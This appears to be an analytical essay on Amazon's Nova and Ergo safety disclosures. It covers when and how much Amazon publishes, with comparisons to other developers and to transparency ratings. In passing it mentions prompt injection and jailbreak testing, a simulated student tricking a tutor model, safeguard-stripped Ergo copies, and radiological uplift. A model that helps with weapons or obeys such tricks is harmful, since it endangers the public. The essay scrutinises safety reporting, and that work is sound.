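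AWS does report that Nova Act blocked 96.4% of requests for unsafe activities, such as fraud, and 99.5% of requests to spread stereotypes. Unlike the Nova 2 Lite card, the Nova Act card omits the number of prompts. The margin of error on the 96.4% would be about 2.3 points with 250 prompts and about half a point with 5,000. Both rates cover malicious requests from users, so they don't measure how well the agent protects well-meaning users from prompt injection.

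OpenAI's card for o3 is only a partial example of how to report prompt injection testing. It measures whether o3 follows the right instruction when messages conflict, which is a related problem. In one test, OpenAI told o3 to act as a maths tutor and not give away an answer, and a simulated student tried to trick it into doing so. o3 withheld the answer 91% of the time when the instruction was in the system message, which has the highest priority. But the student typed its messages as a user, so the test doesn't cover instructions injected through a web page or document that the model reads as part of its work.

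### How the standard has moved

OpenAI has since added new subjects to its cards. For GPT-5.1, one of the models Amazon compared with Nova 2 Pro, OpenAI extended its basic safety tests to mental health and emotional reliance. The mental-health tests cover conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional-reliance tests check for answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

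By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had separate sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, and mental-health tests with simulated hostile users. A simulated user can respond to what the model has just said, unlike a fixed list of prompts.

The Nova cards don't cover emotional reliance. This omission matters because AWS lists conversational assistants among the systems that customers can build with Nova 2 Lite, and people in distress do write to whatever chatbot is available. It is partly excusable because Amazon sells Nova mainly to businesses, and people are unlikely to rely emotionally on a model that summarizes invoices.

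OpenAI and AWS differ in the same way on health. OpenAI tests how its model handles the subject. AWS tells customers that it didn't design Nova 2 Lite to give specialized advice in medicine, law or finance, and that they shouldn't rely on it for professional guidance. A warning takes less work than a test, and it doesn't reach the people who use those customers' products, such as someone asking a pharmacy's chatbot about a double dose.

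### Whether a weaker model needs less disclosure

Amazon doesn't argue in its Nova reports that it should disclose less than its rivals. The best defence it could give would go roughly like this:

1. Nova models are less capable than the best models on the market.
2. Less capable models are less dangerous.
3. A developer should publish safety evidence in proportion to the danger.
4. So Amazon can reasonably publish less than the leading developers.

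Nova trails the leading models in general ability, though by less than its reputation suggests. In Amazon's own benchmarks, Nova 2 Pro correctly answered 81.4% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, against 91.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It fixed 61.5% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it beat all five rivals on a simulated telecom help desk (92.7%) and on a test of following precise instructions. Amazon also advertises "frontier-level intelligence" for the Nova 2 family, which makes it hard for Amazon to claim in its safety documents that the models are behind the frontier.

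Severe risks depend more on a model's dangerous abilities, which its general ability doesn't reliably predict. Premier trailed GPT-4.5 by 14 points on GPQA Diamond but outscored expert virologists on their own subject. Nobody could have learned from a maths or coding score that Nova 2 Lite would help people plan radiological attacks. So a developer has to publish dangerous-capability results before it can ask outsiders to accept the first premise, and those results are a large part of what the argument is supposed to excuse it from disclosing.

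A defender could argue that a rough test is enough when a model is far from dangerous capability, as Premier was in AI research. Amazon has also largely met the objection by publishing evaluations of Premier and Nova 2 Lite. The exception is Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon says it tested in detail. Amazon promised separate safety reports only for models that become generally available, and Nova 2 Pro apparently never did.

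The second premise fails for ordinary harms. A model doesn't need to be brilliant to insult a customer, invent a fact or leak a password, and weaker models are often worse at avoiding such mistakes. OpenAI's own figures show this for o3 and its smaller sibling:

| Failure | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts about people | 33% | 48% |
| Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | About 4.5% | About 13% |
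| Giving away the answer as a maths tutor, despite a system message | 9% | 31% |
| Failing on StrongReject | 3% | 4% |

The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on jailbreaks and clearly worse on everything else in the table. If companies should disclose more about models that are more dangerous, a company that sells small, cheap models to businesses has more reason to publish these rates.

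Amazon is most open about weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, where being behind the frontier would best justify disclosing less. It is least open about refusals, jailbreaks and bias, where being behind doesn't justify disclosing less.

The third premise is reasonable as a rule for how much testing to do. A small developer shouldn't have to run an 800-person trial for every release. But Amazon has already done the expensive part by running StrongReject, BOLD and its internal benchmarks. Publishing the scores would mainly expose it to some unflattering comparisons.

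### Whether customers can do the testing

Amazon's better reply is that business customers test the models for their own uses, a point AWS makes throughout its service cards. The Nova 2 Lite card gives the example of a shop that wants the model to write catalogue descriptions. AWS would have the shop test the model on its own product data, such as the features of a box of bin bags, and get several people to judge each answer for false claims, offensive language, missing details and poor writing.

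This is good advice, and no published benchmark is a substitute for following it. In a study reported by CyberScoop, the red-teaming company SplxAI built a financial adviser chatbot and gave it 11 security rules. With the same prompts and more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Rules that worked on one model failed on a newer one from the same company. A bank would have missed this if it had relied on a general safety score or on its own tests of the older model.

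Organizations that AWS allows to loosen Nova's moderation have no real alternative to their own tests.

But a customer has to choose a model before it can test one thoroughly, and published scores help it decide which models are worth testing. Its own tests will also focus on its own business. The shop's tests will show whether Nova exaggerates the strength of a bin bag, but probably not whether a persistent visitor can get the shop's chatbot to write threats.

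Rare failures are the hardest for customers to find. If a model fails on one in 1,000 prompts, a tester needs about 3,000 relevant prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Few small businesses will write 3,000 hostile prompts and pay people to read the answers. Amazon has already done this with 6,400 prompts, and every customer could use the results.

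## When the safety results appear relative to launch

Three dates matter for any safety evaluation: when the developer finished the tests, when customers could first use the model, and when outsiders could read the results. Tests can prevent an unsafe release only if they are finished before it. In the Framework, Amazon requires both of its evaluations before deployment and says staff will review the results "during launch processes". If Amazon follows this rule, it already has the results when a model goes on sale, and any later wait is a delay in publishing them.

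Outsiders seldom learn when a Nova model was tested for safety. Krishna and colleagues, for example, don't date any of their tests of Nova 2 Lite. Some of the work, such as Chatterbox's, starts while the model is still in training.

A customer needs the safety results before it commits to a model. A company that starts building on launch day may have written its prompts, trained its staff and signed up its own clients within two months. If it then reads that the model helped people plan radiological attacks, it will probably keep using the model anyway, because switching has become expensive.

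Outside researchers need the safety results while the model is still available to test. Amazon published the detailed evaluation of Nova Premier 68 days after launch, and AWS closed the model to new customers 317 days after launch. Premier has now passed both retirement dates AWS gave, so outsiders probably can't rerun any of the tests.

If safety results come out before launch, a regulator can question the release before anyone gets hurt; if they come out later, it can only investigate. If a company never says when it finished testing, a regulator that relies on public documents can't check that the tests came before the release.

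### What the Framework promises

In a single sentence near the end of the Framework, Amazon promises to release "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security" in documents such as service cards, "in connection with the launch" of a model.

The phrase sets no deadline. A report published two months or even a year after the launch is still connected with the launch in some sense. "Information about" an evaluation is also broad enough to include a sentence saying that Amazon ran the tests.

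Amazon has kept its promise for both Premier and Nova 2 Lite if any launch-day statement about the tests is enough, but for neither if it had to publish the results themselves that day. The mention of service cards favours something closer to the stricter reading, because customers use those cards to choose a model.

A reasonable minimum for Amazon to publish on launch day would be the verdict on each threshold, the scores behind it, the version and date of the model tested, and the outside reviewers' conclusions. Amazon needs most of this for its own launch review. It could reasonably publish the rest later, because someone has to check that transcripts of hacking exercises or answers about pathogens don't reveal anything dangerous, and the analysis of individual attempts takes time to write.

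### The count for the Nova models

| Model | Available | Severe-risk information at launch | Detailed results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 3 December 2024 | Descriptions of expert red teaming | 7 July 2025, as a comparison for Premier | 216 days |
| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | Threshold verdict without scores | 7 July 2025 | 68 days |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | Descriptions of tests; a general statement about weapons in the service card | 27 January 2026 | 56 days |
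| Nova 2 Sonic | 2 December 2025 | Shared technical report | No separate evaluation | None to count |
| Nova 2 Pro and Omni | 2 December 2025, as previews | Descriptions of tests | No separate evaluation | None to count |

The Framework didn't exist when Amazon launched Nova Pro, so the 216 days broke no promise.

The count for Premier starts on 30 April 2025, when AWS announced that the model was generally available, not on the October date on AWS's later product page.

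Amazon gave customers its safety verdict on Nova Premier on launch day but published the reasons later. This is much better than saying nothing, but readers can't assess a verdict without the reasons behind it. The public did not learn until July that, in experts' judgement, Premier had answered 44 biology prompts it definitely should have refused.

The gap between launch and safety results was 12 days shorter for Nova 2 Lite, but its launch documents may have given customers a less accurate picture of what Amazon knew. AWS reported in the December service card that it had no indication that the model increased access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight weeks after the launch, Krishna and colleagues disclosed that Nemesys had found "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain.

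The two statements can both be true if the trial describes the model before Amazon strengthened its filters and the card describes it afterward. But Krishna and colleagues don't say when Amazon added the filters, so readers can't tell from their report whether these were in place on 2 December. Gupta and colleagues describe a model that Amazon tested, fixed and retested before release. If that model was Nova 2 Lite, Amazon fixed the problem before launch but didn't tell customers about it at launch.

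The same paper, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, estimates how much the model helped. The January report left those estimates out. If the paper concerns Nova 2 Lite, the estimates came out at least 211 days after launch.

In their references, Krishna and colleagues give 2 December 2025, launch day, as the date they consulted Amazon's announcement of Nova Act, so someone was apparently working on the report that day. This is a small clue that writing and review, not testing, took up most of the 56 days.

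### Previews and the speech model

Krishna and colleagues promise safety reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". This is narrower than the Framework's wording, which refers to a launch. Amazon launched Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, in the ordinary sense of the word, on 2 December 2025, when it announced them, described them in a technical report and gave some customers what *Amazon Steps Forward* calls "early access".

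Preview status explains the missing reports, at least under the January wording. It is also a decent reason to publish less, because fewer people can misuse a model that Amazon offers only to selected customers. But under this rule, if Amazon drops a model that is still in preview, it never has to publish the report, however long customers have used the model. This seems to have happened with Nova 2 Pro, the most capable text model in the family.

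Preview status can't explain the case of Nova 2 Sonic, which AWS still offered as an ordinary product in November 2026. Amazon may not consider a speech model a frontier model, or it may take "follow-up models" to mean models released after Nova 2 Lite, which would exclude one launched the same day. Either explanation would be reasonable if Amazon gave it. Speech can convey the same instructions as text, but a short statement that Sonic is less capable than Lite in the three dangerous areas would have been enough.

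Amazon's evaluation reports have a fixed date on the first page, but AWS can revise a service card or user guide at any time, which can make it hard to tell what was public at launch. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, shows the same difficulty in Amazon's public summary of the model's training data. Amazon last updated that summary on 27 July 2026, 237 days after launch. A reader can't tell from that date alone whether an earlier version was available in December, or what it contained.

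### How quickly the other companies published

The same count for models from the other three companies gives a mixed picture.

| Model | First available | First safety results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental release | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Scores on OpenAI's safety web page, 14 May 2025 | 30 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | System card, same day | 0 days |
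| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | System card, same day | 0 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | System card, same day | 0 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | System card, same day | 0 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, as a preview | Model card, same day | 0 days |

The table shows when the first results came out, a less demanding standard than the Nova table's, which covers detailed evaluations. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was short, and critics complained about how little it contained. But Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly published long cards with severe-risk results on the day of release, so publishing such results at launch is possible. Haiku 4.5 is a particularly good comparison for Nova 2 Lite because it is also a small, cheap model. Anthropic published its card with the model, seven weeks before Amazon launched Lite without the detailed results.

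A developer that insists on publishing safety results on launch day may shorten the testing or test a version that isn't quite the final one. METR, for example, had 15 days with earlier versions of o3. A zero in the last column therefore means that customers didn't have to wait for the results, but not necessarily that the testers had enough time.

The two longer gaps both caused disputes. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users within days of its experimental release, without publishing a model card or the results of its safety tests. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already done safety testing and red teaming and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

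Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after people could first use the model and 62 days before it became generally available on 17 June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined its models.

The lawmakers' starting date was better because a person can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and millions of people could use this one. Google has since dropped the distinction between experimental and finished models in at least one important case, publishing the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the first day of its preview. Two weeks later, Amazon put Nova 2 Pro into preview and compared it with Gemini 3 Pro.

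OpenAI gave different reasons for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, so it wouldn't get a separate card. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and wasn't more intelligent than o3.

This argument is fair for weapons and cyberattacks, because if o3 is more capable and stayed below OpenAI's limits, GPT-4.1 probably would too. It doesn't work for ordinary refusals, where a weaker model can behave worse. GPT-4.1 did far worse than o3 on StrongReject's jailbreaks, so nobody could have predicted its score from o3's system card. Customers who built on GPT-4.1 in April couldn't see this sort of result until mid-May.

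Amazon could use either defence for some of its models, but not for Nova 2 Lite, which was generally available from the first day and which Krishna and colleagues call "frontier-scale".

### Ergo and the weights Amazon can't take back

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use it through Bedrock or download the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

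The results on Amazon's launch page cover ability, speed and cost. One table compares Ergo with other models on 12 benchmarks of coding, science, machine learning and office work, none of which measure safety.

The license addresses safety through rules for users. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, Amazon forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. It requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users when the model is used for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Amazon also says it hasn't designed or tested Ergo for uses the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

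That last statement is useful to customers because it identifies something Amazon did not test. But a rule against misuse is not evidence of what a misused model can do. The Framework's promise came due on 1 December. To keep it in any meaningful sense, Amazon has to publish Ergo's results on the three thresholds, including those for a copy running without Amazon's filters.

Ergo's benchmark scores make those safety results more urgent than they were for Premier. On FrontierML, a test of machine-learning work, Amazon reports 24.5 for Ergo, 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.9 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Current closed models still do far better than Ergo, with Opus 5.5 scoring 57.5. Premier couldn't complete basic engineering tasks, but Amazon sells Ergo as an autonomous software engineer, so it can't rely on such obvious failures as evidence that Ergo is safe.

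The safety case for Nova 2 Lite doesn't apply to Ergo either. Krishna and colleagues support their conclusion with "dynamic filters and continuous monitoring", and Amazon's Framework describes moderation during use as a "first and last line of defense". Neither protects a downloaded copy of Ergo, which has only the safeguards Amazon trained into the weights.

On 2 December, the day after the release, KIberblick reported that versions with that remaining layer of safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Using them breaks the license, which is a stronger deterrent for legitimate businesses such as banks than for criminals.

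If Amazon had released Nova 2 Lite with open weights and learned about the radiological result only after launch, it could have quickly tightened the filters for every customer on Bedrock, but anyone who had downloaded the model would have kept the old version. Amazon therefore has to assess the risks of an open-weights model correctly before releasing it, and outsiders need to see the evidence before then if they are to catch mistakes in time.

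Hardware limits the danger somewhat. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 GB, and KIberblick puts the minimum at four or eight data-center graphics cards, depending on the type. Few people own such a machine, though anyone with money can rent one. Other companies also sell access to Ergo. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price list updated daily, included Bedrock and eight other providers on 3 December.

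Amazon keeps some influence over larger hosts. A company that sells access to Ergo needs a separate contract if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in twelve months, and Amazon could use that contract to require filters. Smaller hosts only have to follow the license.

A defender of the release could also argue that Ergo may add little to what attackers can already do, because they can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weights model that beats Ergo on most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's table. That could well be right for coding. It is less certain for weapons, because general benchmark scores didn't predict Nova 2 Lite's radiological result. Amazon would have to test Ergo to find out.

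Open weights have one big advantage for outside researchers, who can test the model without Amazon's permission and keep testing it after Amazon loses interest. Some of this testing is cheap. Amazon used 1,681 WMDP questions on biology and chemistry to test Nova. Running them all would cost about $5 at the lowest listed price of $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, assuming 500 tokens for each question and 1,000 for each answer. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, it would cost about $46.

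So expense is no reason to hold back benchmark scores. But hardly anyone outside a large company can pay for an uplift trial with hundreds of people. If Amazon has run such a trial on Ergo, outsiders need those results more than any others and would have the most trouble replacing them.

For a hosted model, a reader needs to know both what the model can do and how well the filters hold. For open weights, what the model can do matters most. If Ergo is well below the thresholds with its refusals removed, a version without safeguards is unpleasant but not a severe risk as Amazon defines it. Amazon would also need to leave a margin below the thresholds, because buyers can train Ergo further and might improve the skills that Amazon tested.

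### What California requires at deployment

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has the deadline that Amazon's promise lacks.

| | Amazon's Framework | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| When to publish | "In connection with the launch" | Before deployment or at the same time |
| What to publish | "Information about" the evaluation | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
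| Which models | "Frontier" models, without a definition | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law lets developers put the required information in a system card or model card and redact parts of it, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. A 56-day wait for the results would violate the law if the model was above the computing limit and the developer had published no adequate summary at launch.

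The law also addresses the excuses raised about previews and open weights. It counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which clearly covers a download on Hugging Face. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A small preview for testers might qualify, but that would be much harder to argue for a preview that customers use for their own business.

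Premier and Nova 2 Lite came out before the law took effect, so their gaps did not violate it. Ergo came out eleven months after the law took effect, and whether the law covers it depends on how much computing power Amazon used.

A rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which KIberblick says 55 billion are active for any one token. The number of tokens needed to reach the limit is therefore

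10²⁶ / (6 × 55 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴

or about 300 trillion. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which was a very large figure for an openly released model. Training Ergo on that much text would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, 13% of the limit. The law also counts reinforcement learning and other later training, which can be substantial for a coding agent, but it would have to add more than six times as much again.

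Ergo is therefore probably exempt from the publication rule, although Amazon calls it a frontier model. The computing limit is a poor measure of danger here because it was meant for the largest training runs and doesn't depend on whether a developer releases the weights publicly.

Amazon could still have duties under the law because of another model. If it has trained even one model above the limit, it counts as a large frontier developer and has to follow its published framework for the models the law covers. A court might have to decide what "in connection with the launch" means for those models.

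## How outside raters score Amazon's transparency

A transparency score measures how much a developer has made public, not how safe its models are. In 2025, Amazon told researchers at Stanford University, "We do not coordinate evaluations with any government entities or AI Safety Institutes." The researchers gave Amazon a point for disclosing this, though someone grading safety practices might have deducted a point for the same answer.

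### Stanford's index

A team led from Stanford has rated AI developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it. Each indicator is worth one point, so disclosing how much water the training used counts as much as disclosing when the company would withhold a dangerous model.

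Amazon, Google, OpenAI and four other companies wrote their own reports in mid-2025. The Stanford team compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or add information.

| | Amazon (Nova Premier) | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
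|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, out of 100 | 39 | 35 | 46 | 41 |
| Risks, out of 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations, out of 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Release, out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Monitoring after release, out of 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Amazon came sixth, just below the average score of 41 and far below IBM's 95. Google scored two points higher than Amazon, but that gap means little because Google gained ten points that Amazon missed, Amazon gained eight that Google missed, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about eleven indicators per company.

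Amazon scored four points higher than OpenAI in total but lower on risks and mitigations. Its lead came partly from data and computing, where it got six of 34 points and OpenAI got at most three. A customer who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that Amazon discloses more about safety.

Some of the points Amazon lost on the model's ingredients matter for safety policy. For example, Amazon doesn't disclose how much computing it used to train Premier, and California's SB 53 applies only to models trained using more than a set amount of computing. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used. Only those two and AI21 Labs published an organization chart with team sizes, so it is normal for a large developer like Amazon not to disclose the size of its safety teams.

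### A point gained and a point lost

The release-stages indicator measures whether a company has disclosed the steps through which it released its model. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which contains Amazon's answers and the scorers' reasons, Amazon at first disclosed nothing about these steps. It earned the point after adding that internal and external customers had used Premier in a "Private Beta" for about four to five weeks before general release.

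The added answer is also useful because Amazon says little about when it tests its models. In it, Amazon wrote that it ran evaluations "between Private Beta and GA [general availability] release" to reduce risks in the final version. So some outside customers had a version of Premier before Amazon had finished testing. That didn't break the Framework, which restricts only public deployment, and Amazon says these customers couldn't pass the beta on to their own users.

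Amazon lost the point for risk evaluation, which goes to companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. It had listed five kinds of risk: the severe risks in its Framework, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. For safety, it cited a service card result that Nova models, on average, responded safely to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts. For severe risks, it added scores from the evaluation by Krishna and colleagues.

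To award the point, the scorers required figures for at least three of the five, and they found them for two. Amazon had already run the fairness benchmark BOLD on Premier, so publishing that score would probably have earned the point.

The scorers were lenient about timing, accepting severe-risk scores that came out 68 days after launch. IBM answered the same question with seven safety scores between 0.81 and 0.87, and worse scores would have counted just as much because the scorers didn't require good results. The four companies that gained this point were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

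Developers can earn a point on a related indicator by disclosing test results from before and after they add safeguards. Amazon's entire answer was "Not disclosed". Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point.

### How far the scores depend on Amazon's word

Amazon gained another point for stating that it gives nobody specialized access to Nova. Stanford CRFM counts early access as specialized, and outside customers had early access through the private beta. Amazon may have meant that nobody had specialized access after the launch, but the scorers accepted both answers without comment.

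Amazon also wrote that it pays its outside evaluators, and listed METR among them. METR takes no payment, so this was probably a careless answer. Readers rely on such statements to judge how independent a review is. Amazon didn't earn the point here because it hadn't disclosed the terms of the reviews, such as who decides whether the results are published. If Amazon can veto publication, the favourable reviews it has published are weaker evidence.

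Amazon got a point for disclosing a process for reporting flaws, though the scorers noted that researchers who join its public bug bounty agree not to share their findings with any third party, publicly or privately. Amazon got no point for protecting good-faith researchers from legal action, because it hasn't said what its policy is.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because a company can reveal information outsiders couldn't find, though less open companies may also be less willing to take part. Anthropic scored 46 without writing its own report, although it responded to the draft scores. It might have beaten Amazon by more than seven points if both had written their own reports.

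Amazon replied to the rating mainly through its updated answers. For 33 of the 100 indicators, it acknowledged that it doesn't disclose the information, usually without giving a reason that readers could dispute. Google defended some of its refusals, arguing for instance that figures on training compute could expose trade secrets.

### From last place to the middle

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows Amazon last of ten companies in the first index in 2023, with a score of 12 for its older Titan Text model. Amazon's score rose to 41 in 2024, then fell to 39. Part of the rise came from a change in method, because in 2024 the index's researchers began asking companies to submit answers instead of relying only on what was already public.

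Amazon's score fell only slightly in 2025, even though the test became harder. The team replaced more than half the indicators and made others stricter. The average score fell from 58 to 41, though the set of companies also changed.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one, which fits Amazon's record. Selling mainly to businesses doesn't easily explain Amazon's ranking, because the three other companies that do so took the top three places. IBM advertises its models' trustworthiness to corporate buyers.

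The score describes Premier, which AWS has since retired. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the latest edition, so there is no comparable score for Nova 2 or Ergo. Some marks would probably be different for Nova 2 Lite. Amazon gained a point because users could ask to see Premier's reasoning, but Nova 2 Lite hides its reasoning in reasoning mode. Its service card does include a bias score, the kind of figure that was missing for Premier.

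Ergo would gain a point for its open weights, even though releasing them made its safeguards easier to remove.

### The training-data summary for Nova 2 Lite

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries on transparency, which covers whether a summary is clear, complete and accurate, and on usefulness, which covers whether people can act on it. For example, a publisher may want to know whether a developer copied its articles.

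Two days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) gave Nova 2 Lite a C+ for both transparency (72%) and usefulness (62%). Amazon did well on general information but poorly on user data, where it scored 45% for transparency. It also didn't list the large public datasets it had used. Its section on data collected from websites scored only 40% for usefulness, but this is a common weakness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

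In the table of 64 graded summaries in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite has a transparency grade at least as good as that of any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a better usefulness grade than all of them. Google's two models got a C, and every OpenAI and Anthropic model got a D+.

On its page for Amazon Nova 2 as a whole, the Lab writes that it could not find a summary. That page links to the same product page as the Nova 2 Lite assessment, so it is probably an old entry from before the Lab found the summary. Amazon may not have published a summary for months after the December launch. According to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), only four providers had published any summaries as of 24 March 2026, all for small or open-source models. But the Lab says these documents are very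 hard to find, so it could have missed an early version.

The Lab lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't seem to have one, including Nova 2 Sonic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The C+ is better than Stanford's marks. Stanford gave Amazon only two points out of 12 for disclosing how it acquired Premier's training data and none out of five for describing the data. But the two groups assessed different models about a year apart, and the Lab did so after the EU requirement took effect. They also scored incomplete answers differently. Amazon told Stanford that it had licensed content from the New York Times, but got no points for this because it didn't say whether it had other licensed sources. The Lab uses percentages, so an incomplete answer can still earn partial credit.

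Neither result is much evidence of whether Nova is safe to use. A good data summary mainly helps people protect their copyright and privacy, and it may not do even that. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data-transparency policies often fall short of their aims.

### White House commitments and safety grades

In 2023, Amazon and other developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite a study that found no public information from 11 of the 16 signatories on how they were keeping that promise, as of 31 December 2024.

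The security appendix in Amazon's Framework came out after the study, so the study couldn't have counted it. Stanford's scorers did count it, and they gave Amazon the point for disclosing how it prevents theft. A company could therefore fail the first assessment and pass the second, and both assessments could be right. Amazon lost a different point because it left the White House commitments off its list of promises to governments.

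The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to a safety rating, because it grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. Its 2025 editions left Amazon out, presumably because the Institute focuses on developers it considers closer to the frontier. METR's survey of safety frameworks includes Amazon, but it compares the policies without grading them.
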